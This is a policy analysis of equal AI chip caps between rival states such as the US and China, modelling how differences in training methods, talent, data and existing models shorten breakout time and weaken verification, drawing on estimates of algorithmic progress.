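# Hidden advantages in methods, talent and data under equal AI chip caps

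## What does an equal chip cap make equal?

A chip cap is an agreed limit on the combined computing capacity of the AI chips a state may hold or use. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that large AI models need. A cap is one way for rival governments to keep each other from building AI systems that both consider too dangerous. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement.

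Suppose two states agree that each may hold chips with the total capacity of 100,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Each also promises not to build a certain kind of system, such as one that could carry out AI research with no people involved. Even if inspectors visit the data centres on both sides and confirm that the chip counts are within the limit, one state could be much closer to building the forbidden system. Its researchers may know how to get the same result with a quarter of the arithmetic. It may have more people who can find such improvements, better data to train on, or a finished model that already has most of the forbidden system's abilities. The cap equalises the amount of hardware, but it may not equalise how soon each state could have the system if it decided to cheat, which is what the other government wants to know.

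### From chips to time

Physical compute is the computing capacity that inspectors can count. They can count it in chips, but chips differ in power, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. This is the capacity of one H100, so a state with weaker chips may hold more of them under the same cap. Inspectors can also count compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. The size of a training run is the total FLOP used in it. The two units convert into each other. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 100,000 H100s working for 100 days deliver about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

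A developer's efficiency multiplier is the physical compute a reference developer needs to reach a given capability, divided by the physical compute this developer needs to reach it. If the reference developer needs 10^27 FLOP to train a model that passes a given test, and a second developer needs only 2.5 × 10^26, the second has a multiplier of 4. Effective compute is physical compute times the multiplier, so 100,000 H100s give the second developer as much effective compute as 400,000 give the reference developer.

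The size of real multipliers is an empirical question, but people who design inspections already allow for large ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithmic progress may be fast enough to drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do.

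The other terms concern time. Breakout time runs from a state's decision to break the agreement until it has the forbidden capability. If a state decides on 1 January and has its system on 1 October, its breakout time is nine months. Detection time runs from the start of the violation until another party has convincing evidence of it. If the forbidden training run begins on 1 January and the other party has convincing evidence from odd power readings by 1 April, detection time is three months. Response time is how long that party then needs to offset the violation. It might need four months to bring idle chips back into service and catch up. The safety margin is breakout time minus detection time and response time, which is two months in this example. If the margin is negative, the response comes too late.

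The subtraction assumes that the violation starts on the day of the decision. If a state first spends two months of its breakout time on lawful preparation, there is nothing to detect during those months, so the real margin is two months smaller.

This example compares two states using invented figures. The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the follower is the state behind it. A state can lead in methods without leading in chips, but in this example both states have equal chips under the cap.

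| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Efficiency multiplier | 1 | 4 |
| Effective compute (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Breakout time | 9 months | 5 months |
| Detection time | 3 months | 3 months |
| Response time | 4 months | 4 months |
| Safety margin for the other side | 2 months | −2 months |

The leader's breakout time is shorter by less than a factor of four because some of the work does not run on chips. Even so, under the same cap and inspections, the leader would have two months to spare if the follower cheated, but the follower would be two months too late if the leader did.

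In practice the follower would not know that the multiplier in the second row is 4. It might suspect 2 or fear 10. A government that cannot rule out a large multiplier has to plan as though the margin might be negative, so the uncertainty is itself harmful even if the true advantage is small.

### The Iran deal and the one-year target

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy. A 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that Iran had been two to three months away before the deal. Breakout time covered only getting the material; building a working weapon would have taken longer.

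The negotiators started with a length of time, one year, and then looked for physical limits that would produce it. Iran could enrich uranium with about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates the bomb-grade isotope from the rest. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and could enrich it only to 3.67%, far below what a weapon requires. Engineers know how much a centrifuge of a given type can do in a month, so the negotiators could calculate the year from these limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 for reasons largely unrelated to that calculation.

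That deal also had to account for differences in efficiency between machines. Newer centrifuges enrich several times faster than the old ones, so a count of machines alone would have meant little, and the agreement restricted both the use of advanced models and research on them. This difference was in the hardware, so inspectors could see which type of machine was installed. In a data centre, an inspector can see that a chip is an H100, but how much it yields also depends on the software it runs and what the person running it knows.

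The analogy is also imperfect in three other ways. A bomb needs a certain mass of uranium, while the point at which an AI system becomes forbidden depends on definitions and testing. A partly capable AI model can help its developers build the next one, whereas a partial stockpile of uranium doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster. And the 2015 deal bound one state, which had no bomb, and didn't require its breakout time to equal any other state's. Under an equal chip cap, each state inspects the other and is itself under suspicion, so a difference between their breakout times becomes a grievance in a way that it never was with Iran.

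### Why inspectors can count chips and cannot count know-how

Chips are physical objects that come from a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. An inspector can compare the chips in a building with records of who made and sold them. Chips also use a lot of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 50,000 American homes. Satellites and intelligence services can look for the buildings and power lines. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that compute is easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, and they note that states can broadly track each other's investment in compute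 and power without any cooperation.

Counting chips is still not easy. The same study assumes that developers will be able to spread one training run over many distant sites with little loss, in which case inspectors would need to check small data centres as well as large ones. The supply chain may also become less narrow. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still lets them buy, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks that effort is probably many years behind, but if it succeeds, Western sales records will cover a smaller share of the chips to be counted.

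A government can show an inspector the chips it owns, but it has no comparable way to show that nobody in the country knows a particular training method. A method may be a few hundred lines of code, or a remark about which settings make a large run fail. It needs no factory and draws no power. One researcher can explain it to another in conversation, and deleting the file does not make anyone forget it. Data is bulkier, but it can be copied perfectly, and the disks holding a second copy look like any others.

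Disclosure does not solve this problem, because a state that reveals a method to prove how good it is has given the method away. Harack and colleagues discuss a more general conflict, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less secure. They treat it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. States can partly avoid this conflict when disclosing hardware, because a chip count reveals little about what the chips compute, but describing a training method gives away the secret.

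An advantage in know-how may be short-lived for the same reasons that it is easy to hide. Know-how that its owner can copy easily is also easy for a rival to copy, which helps the follower catch up.

### Four hidden assets

The advantages that may produce a multiplier are worth separating, because they affect breakout time differently and would call for different remedies.

A state's stock of methods is what its developers already know how to do on the day the cap takes effect, including how to design a model, how to order its training data, and how to keep thousands of chips busy at once. Diffusion, the spread of methods by any route from those who found them to others, reduces the advantage this stock gives.

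Researchers who find new methods affect how fast a state's stock of methods grows. Two states could have identical methods when they sign a cap, and one could later pull ahead because it has more or better researchers. Researchers also know things that nobody wrote down, including many approaches that failed. A rival can gain that knowledge by hiring them, but not by copying files.

Much of the data used to train AI models is on the public internet and open to both sides. Some is held privately or by states, and some exists only if a developer pays experts to write it or runs experiments to collect it. More computation cannot always make up for missing examples of a task, so a gap in data may block progress that a gap in methods would only delay.

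A cap on present chips most plainly fails to cover models that are already trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a trillion of them at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte consumer drive. The file preserves the results of all the FLOP used to train it, which may have been done years before the cap, on chips that have since been scrapped. Its owner can train it further, train a new model on its outputs (distillation), or use it for tasks that human researchers and engineers did before (automated AI research).

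Advantages in methods, talent, data and existing models overlap. Researchers know many of the methods, and a trained model reflects its developers' methods and data. An analyst who estimated each advantage separately and multiplied the results would probably count some of it twice. The advantages also take effect at different points. Methods and good data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, researchers can reduce it further during a breakout, and a developer with an existing model may have already done much of the work. A single multiplier is therefore a convenient but rough summary.

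### US-China talks in autumn 2026

The two states correspond to the United States and China, whose governments have so far agreed to nothing close to a chip cap. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping committed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and would not restrain either country's AI development. It classes them not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, the kind of voluntary, non-binding steps that produced the Cold War hotline.

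Trump's remarks after the summit, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, suggest little interest in limits. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". That lead is a lag, meaning how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. He gave no measure for it, so it is best taken as a political judgment. He also said he did not want to open American work up to China, which matters for any plan to even out know-how by sharing it.

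On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This comes closest to addressing hidden advantages, since such tests could reveal some of what chip counts leave out. But it added very little substance, because exchanging testing methods would not require either side to show the other its results.

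Trump and Xi then met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Two months after the Washington announcement, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the governments had agreed in principle to explore the incident mechanism, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. Beijing's account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety risks and for human control of the technology, and did not mention American chip restrictions.

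Those restrictions were tightening at the time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). An equal cap would require Washington to reverse its current policy of keeping the two countries' chips unequal.

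The only new understanding from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and it sets no limit on chips, training runs or research.

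On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next round of the AI dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments had set that round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

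## How does a better training method shorten breakout time?

A better method reduces the arithmetic that a state must do to build the forbidden system. As long as chips are the bottleneck, breakout time falls in the same proportion. Let E be the effective compute the system needs, which is the FLOP that the reference developer would spend on it. Let C be the physical compute that a state's chips deliver in a day, and A the state's efficiency multiplier. The state gains C × A of effective compute each day, so its breakout time in days is

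T = E / (C × A)

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose two states each hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the forbidden system needs 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. At the 40% of rated speed assumed earlier, each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so each state gets about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

The follower, with A = 1, needs about 289 days to break out, while the leader, with A = 3, needs about 96. If detection and response take 120 days together, the other side can stop the follower with more than five months to spare but is 24 days too late to stop the leader. Any multiplier above about 2.4 (289 / 120) allows breakout before the response is complete.

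That threshold depends heavily on E, the scale of training that would produce dangerous capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that nobody knows what that scale is. If E were 3 × 10^26, even the follower would finish in 87 days, and the agreement would fail even if both sides had equal methods. If E were 10^28, a state would need a multiplier of 24 to finish before the other side could respond. A modest advantage in methods matters most between these extremes, where the follower's breakout time is somewhat longer than the time the other side needs to respond.

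Detection time is not fixed either. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that the chance of exposure grows the longer an illicit run lasts. Suppose inspectors have the same chance of finding the run every day and take 90 days on average to find it, and the response then takes another 30. They would have about a 94% chance of catching the follower in time, but the leader's multiplier of 3 would reduce that chance to about 52%.

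Hiding a training run can push the leader's multiplier, A, below 1. In Rahman's simulations, a developer who spreads a run the size of the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B over 625 small sites with ordinary broadband keeps only about 15% of the value of its computation. There is a further penalty because such sites can hold only a smaller model. Even without that penalty, keeping 15% would cut the leader's multiplier from 3 to 0.45, and its secret run would take longer than the follower's open one.

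Part of A is how efficiently a team uses its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP, which is right if the chips run at full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the same run takes 18 days. A team can also double an H100's rated speed by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, if it knows how to do so without making the model worse.

### Turning months of lead into a multiplier

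People usually describe a lead in AI as a number of months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a lead of L years in methods is equivalent to having r^L times as much compute, so a six-month lead is equivalent to having √r times as much. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The next table applies that range to the example.

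| Yearly gain in efficiency | Multiplier from a six-month lead | Leader's breakout time | Lead that beats a 120-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.7 | 167 days | 9.6 months |
| 10x | 3.2 | 91 days | 4.6 months |
| 60x | 7.7 | 37 days | 2.6 months |

So the other side could live with a six-month lead if methods improve threefold a year, but not if they improve tenfold.

This conversion applies only to the part of a lead that comes from methods. Trump has claimed a lead of a year to a year and a half. If methods explained all of it and improved 3x a year, the multiplier would be 3 to 5.2. But some of the lead presumably comes from better access to chips, which an equal cap would take away.

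The value of r should also come from the period when the leader built its lead. If a treaty later slowed progress to 1.5x a year, a lead worth 1.7 at signing would still be worth 1.7, and a follower that had to rediscover everything alone would need about 16 months to make up what the leader had gained in six. A follower can also catch up in less time than the leader took to build its lead. In an illustrative model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind a paused leader, but with as much compute, reaches the leader's level in 4.4 months because it has more computing capacity for research than the leader had at the same stage.

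### Better methods now, or better researchers

A state can have better methods today (a lead in level) or researchers who improve its methods faster (a lead in growth). The simple formula covers only a lead in level, because it holds A constant throughout the breakout.

To include growth, let efficiency rise at a continuous rate g, the natural logarithm of r. At 3x a year, g is about 1.1 a year, or 0.003 a day. On day t the state gains C × A × e^(gt) of effective compute. Adding this up from the start to day T gives (CA/g)(e^(gT) − 1). Setting that total equal to E and solving for T gives

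T = (1/g) ln(1 + gE/(CA))

When g is close to zero, this reduces to the simple formula. The next table gives the results for the same chips and the same E.

| Efficiency growth during breakout | Breakout time, A = 1 | Breakout time, A = 3 | Multiplier that beats a 120-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 96 days | 2.4 |
| 1.5x a year | 251 days | 92 days | 2.3 |
| 3x a year | 208 days | 85 days | 2.0 |
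| 10x a year | 165 days | 75 days | 1.6 |
| 60x a year | 129 days | 65 days | 1.1 |

Continued improvement in training methods helps the follower more than the leader, because the follower's longer run leaves more time for it. At 3x a year, it saves the follower 81 days and the leader about 12. This narrows the gap between them but makes the agreement less safe, because both finish sooner and a smaller multiplier is enough to finish before the response.

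Within a single breakout, starting with better methods matters more than improving them faster. A state with A = 3 whose methods improve threefold a year needs 85 days, while a state with A = 1 whose methods improve tenfold a year needs 165. Over years of compliance, faster improvement matters more, because the second state gains 3.3-fold on the first each year. It makes up a threefold deficit in about 11 months and then pulls ahead. Negotiators who expect a cap to last a decade therefore have more reason to worry about the other side's researchers than about its present methods.

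Training methods would probably keep improving under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and finds that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But a few large innovations may account for most of the gains, so ruling out half of the innovations could have prevented much more or much less than half of the progress.

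If methods keep improving, a fixed cap weakens even when neither state leads. At 3x a year, a state that starts with A = 1 passes the threshold of 2.4 in under ten months of lawful research. Both *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and *The Closing Window* conclude that limits on training compute must come down as methods improve. Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run low enough to leave some room for such progress. A tenfold margin would last about two years at 3x a year and seven months at 60x.

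### When the method cannot change mid-run

The logarithmic formula holds only if a state can add each improvement to its run as soon as someone finds it. Faster code or better data may be easy to add partway through, but a new network design can mean starting again. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) note in *The longest training run* that a developer may have to commit to a training recipe more or less at the start. In that case, it has to choose between starting now and waiting for a better recipe.

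Waiting another day before training reduces the total time only if that day's progress shortens the run by more than a day. Each day of progress shortens the run by g times its length, so waiting helps only while the run would take longer than 1/g. At 3x a year, 1/g is 332 days. The follower's run takes 289 days, so the follower does best to start at once, and its breakout time is 289 days rather than the 208 in the table. At 10x a year, 1/g is 159 days, so the follower does best to wait 95 days and then train for 159, a total of 254. The leader's run takes 96 days, so the leader does best to start at once in both cases.

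Waiting also helps a violator avoid detection, because inspectors can't find a forbidden run until it starts. If methods improve 10x a year, inspectors have 159 days to find the run, rather than the full 254. If methods improve 60x a year, the follower's best plan is to wait 105 days and train for 89. The run would then finish before a 120-day response could, even if the follower had no lead in methods.

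The same calculation gives an upper limit on how long any developer should train. Epoch AI, which published the 2022 study, has since put that limit at 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2), allowing for progress in methods and hardware. Rahman adds growth in spending and gets about 4.5 months at current rates. Under a treaty that slowed progress in methods to 50% a year and nearly froze hardware and spending, the limit would rise to about 740 days. Restrictions on research would therefore make long runs worthwhile again for violators, giving inspectors more time to detect those runs.

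### Time that better methods do not save

Some of the work in a breakout does not run on chips. A state may have to gather staff, move hardware and prepare data before training, and test the model afterwards. If this work takes P days, breakout time is P + E/(CA), and no multiplier can bring it below P. In the earlier table of invented figures, breakout takes nine months with a multiplier of 1 and five months with a multiplier of 4. Those times correspond to about 3.7 months of work that does not run on chips and 5.3 months of training at A = 1.

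As before, inspectors have nothing to detect if the preparation is lawful. But if they can recognise it as a violation, and it adds 60 days to the leader's 96, they have 156 days, which is enough for a 120-day response. The threshold then rises from 2.4 to about 4.8.

Hardware failures and bugs can also delay a run. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 failures a day. Developers can work around broken chips, so these delay a run much less than a bug that ruins the model, which Sevilla and colleagues note can force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. One restart at the halfway point would stretch the leader's 96 days to 145, long enough for the other side to respond. A team that has managed runs of this size before is less likely to need a restart, so its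 experience could matter as much as its multiplier.

The formulas also apply only if compute alone is enough to produce the forbidden capability. A state whose model lacks data for a necessary task can reach E on schedule and still have a system that fails the test. A state that already has a strong model, however, can break out sooner. If that model supplied 80% of the effective compute, the follower could do the rest in 58 days, less time than the leader would need to train from scratch with A = 3. Scher and colleagues would allow only 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that predate their treaty, a tenth of the limit for new ones.

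## How large are efficiency gains, and do they hold at capped scale?

Whether the other side could tolerate a six-month lead in methods depended on r, the yearly gain in efficiency. The breakout calculations used values of r from 3x to 60x. Much of that range comes from researchers measuring different things under the name "algorithmic progress". None of them set out to measure the gap between two developers at the same moment, which is the measurement needed for a treaty.

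### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of performance and measure how much training compute each later method needs to reach it. By this measure, efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that the result depends heavily on the level chosen. Early methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so later methods seem to save little.

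For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started instead from a formula. It predicts a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, from its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = c + a/N^p + b/D^q

Here c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to data. The researchers then give N and D more weight each year, so the formula treats a 2023 model as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2012 model with the same N and D. The growth rate that best fits hundreds of past models is about 3x a year, or a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

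This formula assumes that every developer has the same efficiency at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in 2026 by one of the 2024 study's authors, concedes that this assumption is clearly false and that dropping it could change the estimate substantially. The assumption is a bigger problem for a chip cap, because it rules out the differences in efficiency between developers that the two states worry about.

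In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability with tests instead of loss, placing 179 models on a single scale built from 38 benchmarks. They found that within families of Meta's Llama models that share a recipe but differ in size, the score rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Among frontier models, scores rise by 0.297 a year beyond what growth in compute explains. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

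The weak point is the 0.168 figure, which is based on 12 models. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of 5x and 4x, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and with error margins the estimates range from 1x to 50x. The smaller the estimated effect of compute, the more of the improvement is attributed to methods. Because 0.168 is used in an exponent, a small error in it produces a large error in r.

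MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen or so levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast that record fell. The median fall is 16x a year and a weighted average is about 60x. Individual levels range from 2x to almost 30,000x, which is a reason for caution about the method. A commenter objected that wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point at some levels, so the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. His overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.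 The commenter's own forecast for one capability level over the following year implied a fall of about 13x, so the two disagreed more about how far to trust the method than about the likely number.

### Which estimate applies to a breakout

Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the cost of doing something falls after someone first does it. The two studies led by Ho are meant to measure progress at the frontier, which is how much more the best developers can do because of better methods.

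Distillation helps developers catch up with the frontier much more than it helps them advance it. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. But this was possible only because the teacher already existed. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude the distilled models they can identify from their main estimate. Scher includes distilled models because developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones.

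Which rate to use for a treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. The frontier rate is the better guide if nobody has built the forbidden system, because a violator would have no existing system to copy. If a developer built it, or something close to it, before the agreement, the catch-up rate applies to anyone who can access its outputs.

The estimates also differ in how much of training they cover. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later estimates capture some gains from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but developers publish too little about the compute they use there for anyone to measure a trend. Epoch AI's best guess for all training together is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That rate would make the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient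 as OpenAI's GPT-2 of six years earlier, which the estimate's author finds hard to believe because their designs do not look that different.

Better data may explain part of the puzzle, since all these estimates count it as an improvement in method. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the gain, but notes signs that new designs and reinforcement learning had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching to the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

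Changing both the recipe and the data yields 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7). Patel and Han nevertheless find the two gains mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect accounts for 88% of the variance in test scores. They also warn that their runs, which used at most 10^19 FLOP, were too small to show some of the gains that larger models get.

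*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, is similarly sceptical. It puts the improvement in the core learning algorithm since 2018 at under 10x, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. As a check, it uses nanochat, a project that matches GPT-2's performance for $73, down from about $43,000 for the original in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Its guessed breakdown is 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from tuning the software to the chips. Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9x a year.

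The last column of this table converts each estimate into the multiplier that a six-month lead in methods would give.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Multiplier from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small pre-training runs | 1.57x | 1.3 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6x | 2.4 |
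| Epoch AI | All training (a judgment) | 10x | 3.2 |
| Scher | Catch-up, with distilled models | 16x to 60x | 4.0 to 7.7 |

In the earlier example, a leader needed a multiplier of about 2.4 to finish before a 120-day response. The middle estimate for a six-month lead is almost exactly that, so a negotiator can't tell from the published evidence whether such a lead would be enough.

### Gains that grow with scale

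These yearly figures are all based on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while looking for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer, such as the optimiser or the way it encodes word order, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The full set of changes, including the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings. Adding published estimates for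 improvements they had not tested, including data, brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

In experiments across a range of model sizes, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs widened with compute. It was 7.9x at around 10^15 FLOP and 29x at a stricter loss target. But old-style and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the newer components seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every size.

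Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data also yields a larger gain in larger runs. The 2020 "Kaplan" rule put most additional compute into bigger models, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected this by increasing model size and data in equal proportion.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for 2023 training runs, its extrapolation gives an efficiency gain of 352x from the move from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6x from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360x. The first two gains depend on compute scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20x.

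*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined efficiency gain of 3.5x on a model of 165 million parameters. Drawing on earlier literature, the paper puts the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the result is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. AI capabilities also rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks is easier to explain by better data. The experiments make it plausible that some large gains depend on scale, but the 88% figure is much less certain.

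### What a lower cap would do to the leader's advantage

Rival states already use the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which are both public, so the gains from them, however large, give neither state an advantage. Using r to convert months of lead into a multiplier therefore overstates what the lead is worth if much of r comes from old, shared methods becoming more valuable as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each word. If developers train such models with more compute every year, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer. A leader with this technique would be about twice as efficient as a follower without it, and the gap would be the same several years later.

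Direct comparisons of two developers at about the same time are a better guide, but there are few of them. According to Josephson, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, while that of Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s. That suggests a multiplier of about 11 for two strong models released within months of each other. This is an extreme case, since the commenter who challenged Scher's method described Llama 3.1 405B as a model that made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute. But it shows that the gap between real developers can be larger than any needed in the breakout example, and here the developer with fewer chips was more efficient.

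Suppose the leader has a secret method that is more valuable at larger scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Assume the secret method's advantage grows at the same rate, from 2x in a run of 10^25 FLOP to 4x at 10^26 and 8x at 10^27. This table shows what the method is worth if the leader uses all its chips in one run for 120 days, at 40% of their rated speed.

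| Cap (H100-equivalents) | Compute in 120 days | Multiplier from the secret method | Multiplier from a method worth 3x at any scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 | 3 |

Lowering the cap from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the follower's effective compute by a factor of 100 and the leader's by about 400. A tight cap therefore narrows an advantage that grows with scale, as well as lengthening breakout times, but it doesn't reduce the advantage from a method that works equally well at every scale.

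A chip cap would have to be very low to shrink the leader's efficiency advantage. With 100,000 H100s, a violator could complete a run about 30,000 times as large as the largest one in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, so any method that improves efficiency at today's frontier would still do so. A limit on the size of individual runs, like the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, wouldn't shrink the advantage in a breakout either, because a state that is breaking out would no longer observe the limit.

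### Gains that training counts miss

Post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities for little additional compute. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual post-training techniques are usually equivalent to 5x to 30x more training compute. It also lists an estimated gain of about 10x on some science and mathematics tests for early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A state with a better technique could apply it to a model it already has, and inspectors who looked only for large pre-training runs would see very little sign of it.

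Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, but he names xAI's Grok 4 as one that used a lot of post-training compute. Compute counts that leave out reinforcement learning become less accurate as developers use more compute for it.

The usual count also leaves out compute used for other models. If a developer trains a large teacher model and distils it into a student, the student's count excludes the teacher's compute. The same applies to a model trained on text that another model generated. An agreement that limits FLOP per model would have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student, or a model that took a lot of compute to produce could be counted as using little.

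Some savings in training compute are offset by greater compute use when the model runs. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does better on tests than Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a training efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. But it writes so many more words in working out its answers that it takes more compute to run. Counting only training FLOP would miss this increase. Under a chip cap, the extra compute comes from the same limited stock of chips, so a state that needed to run many copies at once would lose part of the gain.

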